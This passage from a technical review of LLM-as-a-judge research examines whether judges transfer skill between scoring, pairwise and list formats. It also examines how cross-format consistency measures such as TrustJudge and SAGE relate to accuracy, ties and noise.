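Averaging two models can help by cancelling some of their individual errors. To check for this, Kim and colleagues merged pairs of Mistral judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. The merged judges did slightly worse than single ones, scoring 0.517 on grades and 72.2% on pairs, so the benefit of merging seems to depend on training the judges on different formats. However, the judges in each same-format pair had learned from identical examples, so they probably shared many errors that averaging couldn't cancel.

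The grading judge got better at grading after it was merged with a judge trained only to compare answers. This is some evidence that the two judges share a common criterion, although the pairwise training may simply have taught the model to read answers more carefully.

The format of the judge's replies was less robust. With task arithmetic, another merging method, the judge often failed to give a valid verdict, for example by writing a number when it had to choose between two answers.

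Kim and colleagues also tested each merged judge in both formats. The judge compared the two answers in a pair directly, then graded them separately, with the higher grade counting as its choice. On MT-Bench pairs, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 70.8% of the time when comparing and 63.2% when grading. This 7.5-point gap was smaller than GPT-4's gap of 11.9 points and the 21.0-point gap of Auto-J, which had also learned both formats.

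Despite its small gap between formats, the merged judge was less accurate than GPT-4 in both formats on these pairs. Equal grades counted as errors, so part of each gap may come from ties. A judge can also be similarly accurate in both formats but give different verdicts on individual pairs.

### Building pairs from single answers

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, whose method is called CPA, reports the opposite result. Its judges only have to assess whether one answer meets one criterion, such as being free of hallucinations.

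The extra training pairs come from the single answers. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match the intended labels. In one example, the original answer gives tips on how to pickpocket a stranger and fails a safety criterion, while the new answer refuses and passes.

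The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria. On single answers, they measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of true cases it finds.

| Judge training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
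| Merged | 86.6 |
| Both together | 90.4 |

Here joint training scored highest on all six criteria, averaging 2.5 points more than training on single answers alone. Merging scored lower than single-answer training. The merged judges' average score fell as the pairwise judge's share rose, from 86.6 at a quarter to 83.4 at half and 81.3 at three quarters.

The 2.5-point gain in macro-F1 may not come from the pairwise format. Joint training used nearly twice as many examples, and half the answers in the pairs were new. The researchers did not train a judge with those new answers added as single answers with their own labels. If that had raised macro-F1 as much, the gain would be due to the new answers and not to comparing them. They also trained each judge only once, so the reported variation covers repeated runs of the same judge but not repeated training.

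### Why the two studies disagree

The CPA paper explains the disagreement through the shape of the two losses. Suppose one weight would ideally be 0 for judging single answers and 1 for judging pairs. An equal merge sets it to 0.5 regardless of how much either format depends on it. Joint training takes that into account. If *h* measures how steeply a format's loss rises as the weight moves away from its ideal value, and *w* is the share of single answers in the training data, joint training settles near

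$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_{\text{single}}\,\theta_{\text{single}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pairs}}\,\theta_{\text{pairs}}}{w\,h_{\text{single}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pairs}}}$$

When *w* is 0.5 and *h* is 9 for single answers and 1 for pairs, joint training sets the weight to 0.1. This is close to the best value for single answers because the loss on pairs hardly depends on this weight. If both losses were equally steep, joint training would give 0.5, the same as merging.

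On this account, pairs help a pointwise judge most when the two formats don't conflict and the pairs are very sensitive to the criterion. CPA's pairs come from the pointwise data, so the formats shouldn't conflict. A judge that labels both answers correctly can also pick the right one. The pairs should be sensitive to the criterion because the two answers are meant to differ in little else.

The paper then attributes the success of merging in Prometheus 2 to pairs that were collected separately from the graded answers, but Kim and colleagues made their pairs from the graded answers. Their grading data had 20,000 instructions with five answers each, one for every grade from 1 to 5. They formed all ten pairs from each set of five and made the answer with the higher grade the winner. Only the written comparisons were new. A judge that graded all five answers correctly would also choose correctly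 in all ten pairs, so by CPA's reasoning the two formats shouldn't have conflicted.

How the pairs are built may still matter, because two answers graded 5 and 2 can differ in length, tone and content at once, which makes it harder to learn what decided the label. CPA is meant to produce pairs with fewer differences, but in its pickpocketing example the refusal has almost nothing in common with the original answer.

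The prompts differ too. CPA's pairwise prompt is the pointwise prompt with room for a second answer. Prometheus 2's pairwise prompt leaves out the descriptions of the five grades, so its two formats differ more. Each CPA judge learned one yes/no criterion, while Prometheus 2 learned 1,000 criteria and five grades. Neither study varied these features one at a time. Training the same model on both kinds of pairs, with the same questions and prompts, would show whether the pairs explain the opposite results.

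### Larger mixtures

Training a judge on several formats together doesn't have to make it worse at any of them. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the SFR-Judge models on 680,000 examples of ratings, pairwise choices and yes/no questions. They used direct preference optimisation, mostly on correct and incorrect evaluations of the same material. In 15% of the examples, the model instead has to reconstruct the answers from an evaluation.

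The table gives average results on seven pairwise, four rating and two yes/no benchmarks. The rating figures are correlations with reference ratings, and the others are accuracies. The pairwise figures use the better of two answer orders, which overstates every judge's accuracy.

| Judge | Pairwise | Ratings | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before judge training | 71.3% | 0.55 | 82.4% |
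| SFR-Judge-8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved in all three formats, so one small judge can learn them together. But these results don't show whether training on one format helped with the others. To see which parts of the training data mattered, Wang and colleagues removed kinds of exercise, such as the backwards task, but never a whole format.

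Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, training their FARE judges on 2.5 million examples across five tasks. Besides comparing and rating answers, the judges find mistakes in individual steps of a solution and check whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer. During training, the model writes four evaluations of each example and learns from one that reached the right verdict.

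The 20-billion-parameter FARE judge, trained on five tasks, chose correctly in both orders on 64.3% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 60.0% for the much larger J1 judge, a pairwise specialist. Much of FARE's skill came from its starting model, gpt-oss-20b, which already scored 59.4%. Judge training added 15.3 points on When2Call, a test of decisions about using software tools, but only 0.6 on RM-Bench.

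### One form of reply for any number of answers

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues sample repeatedly, replies in the same form whether it is given one answer, two or many. It writes principles for the question, uses them to critique the answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Unlike a usual pointwise judge, it reads all the answers together.

Its reinforcement learning uses a similarly general rule. With several answers, the judge gets a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. Scores of 8, 6 and 3 for pasta answers A, B and C would give +1, but 8, 8 and 3 would give −1. With a single answer, the score has to match the label exactly.

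Liu and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter version on sets of several answers from the RMB benchmark. One test paired the best answter with each rival in turn, and the model had to pick the best answer every time. The other gave the model the whole set at once. On helpfulness questions, accuracy was 62.1% with pairs and 62.3% with the full list. On harmlessness questions, it was 57.5% with pairs and 57.0% with the full list. Both tests require the best answer to beat every rival, so the drop in accuracy expected from having more rivals applies equally to both.

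The judge also improved on single answers. On ReaLMistake, a test of spotting errors, a score of 50 is chance and 100 means that every correct answer ranks above every faulty one. The judge scored 72.2, compared with 65.8 for the general-purpose model Gemma-2-27B. But training had included single answers, pairs and longer lists, so neither result shows transfer to a new format.

Comparing DeepSeek-GRM with a pairwise judge trained from the same model comes closer to testing whether mixed training helps. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks, and the pairwise judge averaged 67.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pairwise judge did worse because it wasn't trained on single answers. However, DeepSeek-GRM's average fell to 67.5 when they removed its written principles, so the principles could account for the whole lead.

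### Learning formats one after another

The order of training can matter as well as the mixture. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, a judge that learned scores, then pairs, then lists was worse at giving exact scores than one that also had a final round on all three. They added that round because they expected later formats to overwrite earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on FARE's data avoids a strict sequence because every batch has the same mix of tasks, with pairs making up about a third.

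Developers often train a finished judge further for a special purpose, which could also make it less accurate in other formats. Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on another 12,500 pairs, all about answers based on supplied documents. It then scored 55.6% on a specialised benchmark, about 10 points more than Llama-3.1-8B trained directly on the same pairs, and lost little accuracy on general pairs. But they tested general ability only with pairwise comparisons, so the judge may have become worse at ratings or yes/no questions.

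### Leaving a format out

To test transfer, researchers can train a judge in one format and test it in another, keeping the questions and the criterion the same. They can then compare its results with those of the same model before judge training, which show what it could already do, and with those of a judge trained in the tested format, which show what training in that format can achieve. The CPA and Prometheus 2 experiments include both comparisons, although neither was designed to make them.

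| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Trained in the other format | Trained in the tested format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Pairs | Yes/no on single answers | 74.5 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Grades | Pairs | 64.1 | 64.8 | 72.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Grades | Pairs | 74.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 |

Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points from training on pairs, about a tenth of the 13.4 points it gained from training on single answers. The pairs came from the same pool of questions and used the same six criteria, so unfamiliar questions can't explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that skill learned from pairs can fail to carry over.

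This still doesn't prove that the judge learned no criterion. Pairs don't teach the cutoff that a yes/no verdict needs, so the judge may have become better at telling good answers from bad but still have the cutoff in the wrong place. Checking whether acceptable answers got a higher probability of "yes" than unacceptable ones would separate these explanations, since that measure needs no cutoff. The judge's accuracy on new pairs would also help show whether it learned much from the training pairs.

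Prometheus 2's results are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues don't specify whether the judges trained on grades compared the two answers in a pair directly or graded them separately. The Mixtral judge did 10 points worse on pairs than the original model. If it graded the answers separately, ties would have counted as errors and could explain much of the fall. The same doubt applies to the small gain for Mistral.

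The original *Prometheus* (2023) trained a judge only on grades, and the judge did well on human preference data by grading the two answers separately. This was a new task in the format it was trained on, so the result isn't a counterexample.

Wang and colleagues also tested yes/no questions on several judges trained on ratings, and in some cases pairs, but not on yes/no verdicts. Prometheus-2-7B averaged 43.6%, Auto-J 43.9% and the rating judge Themis 49.3%, compared with 85.4% for SFR-Judge-8B, which was trained on the format. Some of these errors are probably failures to reply in the requested format, since Prometheus-2-7B also failed to follow a yes/no prompt in the experiments with internal probes. The larger Prometheus 2 judge was trained on the same data and reached 77.8%, so narrow training doesn't affect every model equally.

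Training on more formats may make a judge more adaptable. Flex-Judge's success at ranking lists after training only on grades and pairs suggests this, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier large judges that handled unseen evaluation tasks. FARE's results don't test this, because its training data included all five of its tasks. A stronger test would be to train five versions of such a judge, each without one of the tasks, and compare each version on its missing task with the starting model and the judge trained on all five.

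## Agreement across formats as a test for shallow judging

A finished judge can be tested by showing it the same answers in two formats and counting how often its verdicts match. This avoids the labelled data and several training runs needed to test a judge by leaving a format out of training. If a judge trained on pairs has learned only to choose between "A" and "B", its scores for single answers should often contradict its choices.

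*Cross-format consistency* is the extent to which a judge's verdicts agree across formats. It can be tested even when nobody knows which answer is better, but the results can mislead. Noise and ties can make verdicts inconsistent even when the judge's standard is sound, and a judge can be perfectly consistent while applying a bad standard.

### Conflicts and cycles

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of inconsistency. One is score-comparison conflict, where a judge's scores for two answers don't match its direct comparison of them, such as when it scores A higher but prefers B. The definition also includes every pair where one format gives a tie and the other a winner. A judge that gives A and B 4 out of 5 each and then prefers A therefore counts as inconsistent, even if it thinks A is only slightly better.

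The other kind of violation involves only comparisons. It includes the cycles described earlier and broken chains of ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. The measure is the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one such violation.

Wang and colleagues collected answers from many models to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Their judges scored each answer out of five and compared pairs in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie. Their proposed remedy needs no training. It combines two methods described earlier, expected scores (here on a 100-point scale) and adding up the verdict probabilities from both orders. All figures in the table are percentages.

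| Judge | Conflicts: usual method | Conflicts: remedy | Inconsistent sets of four: usual method | Inconsistent sets of four: remedy | Pairwise accuracy: usual method | Pairwise accuracy: remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 8.1 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
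| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 22.6 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, the remedy removed almost three quarters of the inconsistent sets but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so most of those inconsistencies evidently had little to do with how well the model could tell good answers from bad ones.

Inconsistent ties aren't always a fault. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 3, 2.5 and 2, and a judge can only detect differences of at least a full point. It will tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* counts that as a violation, although the judge has a single, stable scale. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) cites *TrustJudge* for the finding that ties account for 85–90% of violations. In its own tests of six judges, full cycles made up 0.0% of sets of three for every judge.

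### What noise alone predicts

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and each format reports that preference correctly with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and there are no ties, the formats agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When *p* is 0.9, the judge's verdicts in the two formats match on 82% of pairs (0.81 + 0.01). When *p* is 0.6, they match on 52% (0.36 + 0.16), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In each case, the judge's preference is the same in both formats.

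Agreement also depends on which answers the judge compares. If the judge chose independently in each of two formats, using the earlier probabilities for the pasta answers (0.73 for A over B and 0.88 for A over C), its choices would agree 61% of the time on A and B and 79% of the time on A and C.

An agreement rate therefore needs a baseline, which is how often the judge agrees with itself when the same format is repeated. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be those rates for the two formats. If noise is the only difference between the formats, the agreement between them should be close to

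$$a_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \sqrt{(2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)}\right]$$

For example, suppose repeated comparisons agree with each other 82% of the time and repeated scores agree 68% of the time. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, scores and comparisons would agree 74% of the time. An observed rate of 60% would suggest that the judge also favours different things in the two formats.

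### Perfect agreement from a bad standard

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score pasta answer C highest, then A, then B. It would also choose C over A and A over B, and rank the list C, A, B. Its verdicts would agree across all formats and orderings, but they would always put the wrong answer first.

A scalar reward model also passes automatically, whatever its scores measure, because its comparisons come from those scores.

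The table compares four imaginary judges, assuming that there are no ties and that the longer answer is better half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy when scoring | Accuracy when comparing | Agreement between formats | Agreement when repeating a format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right standard, 90% reliable | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Right standard, 60% reliable | 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Always prefers the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
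| Right standard when scoring, prefers the longer answer when comparing | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This test should catch the judge in the last row, because it uses a shortcut in only one format. But its 50% agreement is almost the same as the 52% for the noisy judge with the right standard. Running the judges several times on each format distinguishes the two, because the last judge always gives the same verdicts within a format. No number of repeated runs will identify the judge that uses length in both formats.

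### Consistency as a substitute for labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that consistency can substitute for labelled data. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions from RewardBench 2 and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The judge compares all 15 pairs for each question in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts per version.

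Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs where swapping the order of the answers changes the result. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking that allows ties.

The two measures overlap almost completely. Each pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, so the second measure is at least 15 times the instability. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability of 0.250 implies at least 3.75 changes per question, and the actual figure is 4.08. All thirteen models that Feng and colleagues tested are within one change of their minimums, so contradictions between different pairs add little to those within pairs.

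Those thirteen models were general-purpose ones from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may be steadier. Across the thirteen, the rank correlation between instability and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. For the second measure, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88.

These correlations are strong, but the models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore don't show that making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate. In the J1 experiments, rewarding verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were reordered made a judge more consistent without improving its average accuracy.

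Feng and colleagues also argue that if the correct preferences form a ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of verdicts that would have to change for its preferences to form one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that means at least 4.08 errors in 30 verdicts, or about 14%. The argument is valid, but it gives only a minimum number of errors. The judge that always prefers the longer answer would need no changes and would beat Gemini on both measures.

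Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see, a tendency they call *situational preference*. To test this, they had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. Instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%.

This shows that a fixed rubric helps, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. A pair contains the same two answers in either order, so a criterion that depended only on which answers were present would give the same verdict both times. Such a criterion would instead cause contradictions between different pairs. If that were the main problem, the rubric should have reduced order violations more than instability, but it did the opposite. The rubric may have made individual verdicts less noisy or less sensitive to position. This doesn't rule out the context effects described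 earlier, which are supported by other experiments.

On the hard set, five of six fine-tuned judges had instability 21–35% lower than the models they started from. M-Prometheus-7B's instability was 52.8%, compared with 81.5% for its starting model. So fine-tuning doesn't generally make a judge's comparisons less stable. These tests used only pairwise comparison, though, so they don't show whether the same judges' scores would match their choices.

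The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose instability rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues blame the labels in its training data. In one example, the question is whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. The answer "no" gets a score of 2, while a long list of mostly unrelated questions gets 4. That label rewards length over relevance. But a judge that had fully learned to reward length would have become steadier, so this kind of label can't explain the rise by itself.

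Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions as a human baseline. Their instability was 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while Gemini's compare the model with itself. The results therefore don't show that Gemini is more consistent than an individual person.

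Agreement between judges, like agreement between formats, can come from a shared mistake. Feng and colleagues also describe a debate among several copies of one model. The first copy falsely claimed that no evidence linked the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, which are small pieces of glass formed by impacts. The others accepted this, and together they chose the worse answer.

### Scores against comparisons

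SAGE also tests agreement across formats. Each judge scored every answer twice, and Feng and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. The table gives results for six of the thirteen models.

| Judge | Changed by reordering: easy | Changed by reordering: hard | Scores match comparisons: easy | Scores match comparisons: hard |
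|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 69.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 46.7% | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |

On the hard set, Llama-3.1-8B's scores matched its comparisons more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although reordering changed its verdicts more than twice as often. Across all thirteen models, steadiness under reordering and agreement across formats have a rank correlation of about 0.34 on the easy set and −0.34 on the hard set. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The high correlations with error rates apply only to consistency within pairwise judging, so they don't support using agreement across formats to measure accuracy.

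The ranking of the two models also depends on the prompt. When Feng and colleagues asked for verdicts without explanations, agreement on the hard set rose to 40.4% for Gemini and fell to 31.5% for Llama. Gemini's instability under reordering hardly changed, from 25.0% to 24.4%.

### How ties lower agreement

Independent coin flips in two formats would pick the same winner for 50% of pairs. On SAGE's hard set, agreement between formats is below 42% for all thirteen models. The models' scores and comparisons probably don't really favour opposite answers, so many of the mismatches are likely ties in one format.

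Gemini's results on the easy set support the same conclusion. Its scores matched its comparisons on 72–80% of pairs in four subject areas but on only 34.4% in safety, even though reordering the answers changed 10.0% of its safety verdicts. Perhaps several answers refused a harmful request equally well and got the same score, while the comparison still produced a winner.

Ties alone can cause very low agreement between scores and direct comparisons, though the poorly calibrated internal scoring scale that Feng and colleagues blame for the disagreement may also contribute. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs but declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. Even if GPT-5 never favoured opposite answers, the two formats could agree on at most 44.1% of pairs, made up of the 40.2% without tied scores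 and the 3.9% with a tie in the direct comparison.

A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve this, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it could give any score from 0 to 100. The expected scores in *TrustJudge* help more directly.

Ties also greatly affect how often different judges agree. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI systems for emotional support, three judges compared the same pairs of answers. Any two judges agreed on 66–76% of the pairs when ties were included, and on 82–91% of the pairs where neither declared a tie.

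Leaving out ties creates a different problem, because it removes many of the closest pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare search results in both orders. In one test, Gemma chose the more relevant passage in 50.4% of pairs, chose the less relevant one in 5.9%, and tied in 43.7%. Its accuracy without the ties was 89.5%, but ties became more common as the passages became harder to tell apart, so that figure mostly describes the easier pairs.

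Reporting three figures would be more informative: how often the judge favours the same answer in both formats, how often it favours opposite answers (the only direct contradiction), and how often it gives a tie in only one format.

Other tests have found much higher agreement than SAGE did. For strong judges, Sun and colleagues report average agreement of 88.7% between scores and comparisons, 88.7% between scores and ranked lists, and 95.0% between comparisons and ranked lists.

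### Close answers and repeated verdicts

Both results can be right if the answers in one test were closer in quality than those in the other. GPT-5-Chat's agreement fell from 77.7% to 41.5% when SAGE replaced answers from six models with six answers from one model.

Accuracy also rises as the reference labels get further apart. On pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties, its direct comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. If two formats were independently right that often, they would agree on 55% of the close pairs and 89% of the distant ones. Noise could therefore cause a large difference in agreement between two tests even if the judge used one standard throughout.

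*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured this run-to-run noise by repeating the same comparisons 50 times on 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 most stable questions and 23.6% on the other 15. At 23.6%, two runs of the same format would agree only about 64% of the time, and two different formats can hardly be expected to agree more often.

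The study covers only two older models from one company. It is unclear how much of the variation comes from answer order, because the study describes the order as random in each run but also treats answer A as the one shown first. Much of the variation was probably due to chance, since turning off random sampling reduced it from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

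Changing the format also changes the wording, which has its own effect on verdicts. When the study reworded the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A fair test of format should therefore include a reworded prompt in the original format as a control.

Disagreements between formats on close pairs are also weaker evidence against a judge, as are the reversals between answer orders discussed earlier. Brocai and Becker tested this for answer order, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Six judges compared pairs from each set in both orders, and Brocai and Becker used the verdicts to rank the texts. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency between orders on all pairs correlated at 0.56 with how well the ranking matched the human one, which wasn't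 statistically significant. The correlation was 0.90 on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in human ratings and 0.25 on the closest quarter.

In the most striking case, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of readability texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. When two texts were close in readability, its verdict depended almost entirely on their position, but it still got enough of the more distant pairs right to rank the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano did.

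Brocai and Becker changed only the order of the texts, so applying their result to other formats is an inference. But if a judge scores pasta answer A at 5 and answer C at 1, then repeatedly prefers C in a direct comparison, it has probably used different standards in the two formats. The quality gap between answers should be measured with independent labels where possible, because the judge's own scores may contain the error the test is meant to detect.

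### Checks to use alongside agreement

The most basic check is to run each format several times on the same answers. This shows how much the verdicts vary by chance and allows the judge's usual verdicts to be compared instead of single ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but for the less stable questions even 50 runs weren't enough to reach that level. If scores and comparisons still favour different answers after many runs with the answers shown in both orders, the disagreement probably isn't due to chance.

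Adversarial pairs can expose a shortcut that a judge uses in every format. If the longer answer is wrong, a judge that prefers length will be wrong whether it scores the answers or compares them. But a judge that simply prefers short answers would look good on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so the test set also needs pairs in which the longer answer is right to catch that judge too.

Another check is to keep the same answers but change the criterion. If a judge is asked to choose the most concise correct answer about pasta instead of the most complete one, its choice should change from A to B. A judge that only rewards length would still choose C. The change should have the same effect in every format, so B should get the highest score and win its comparisons.

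The closest experiment in *TrustJudge* asked judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. With the usual method, Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on an average of 52.2% of pairs, which the paper's remedy reduced to 41.5%. These figures count conflicts within each quality, so they don't show whether the judge's preference changed when it was asked about a different quality. RMGAP comes closer to testing this, because the right answer changes with the prompt.

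Finally, one can remove the question and see whether the verdict changes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models that score step-by-step solutions. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution. The paper concludes that these models give more weight to coherent and complete reasoning than to understanding the question.

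A small change when the question is removed isn't always a sign of shallow judging, since a solution may restate the problem or contain an arithmetic error that is visible on its own. The check works better when the right verdict depends on the question. Pasta answer A explains slow cooking on a mountain well but is a useless reply to "Why does bread rise?" A judge that gives it the same high score with the pasta question, the bread question, and no question isn't checking whether it answers what was asked.
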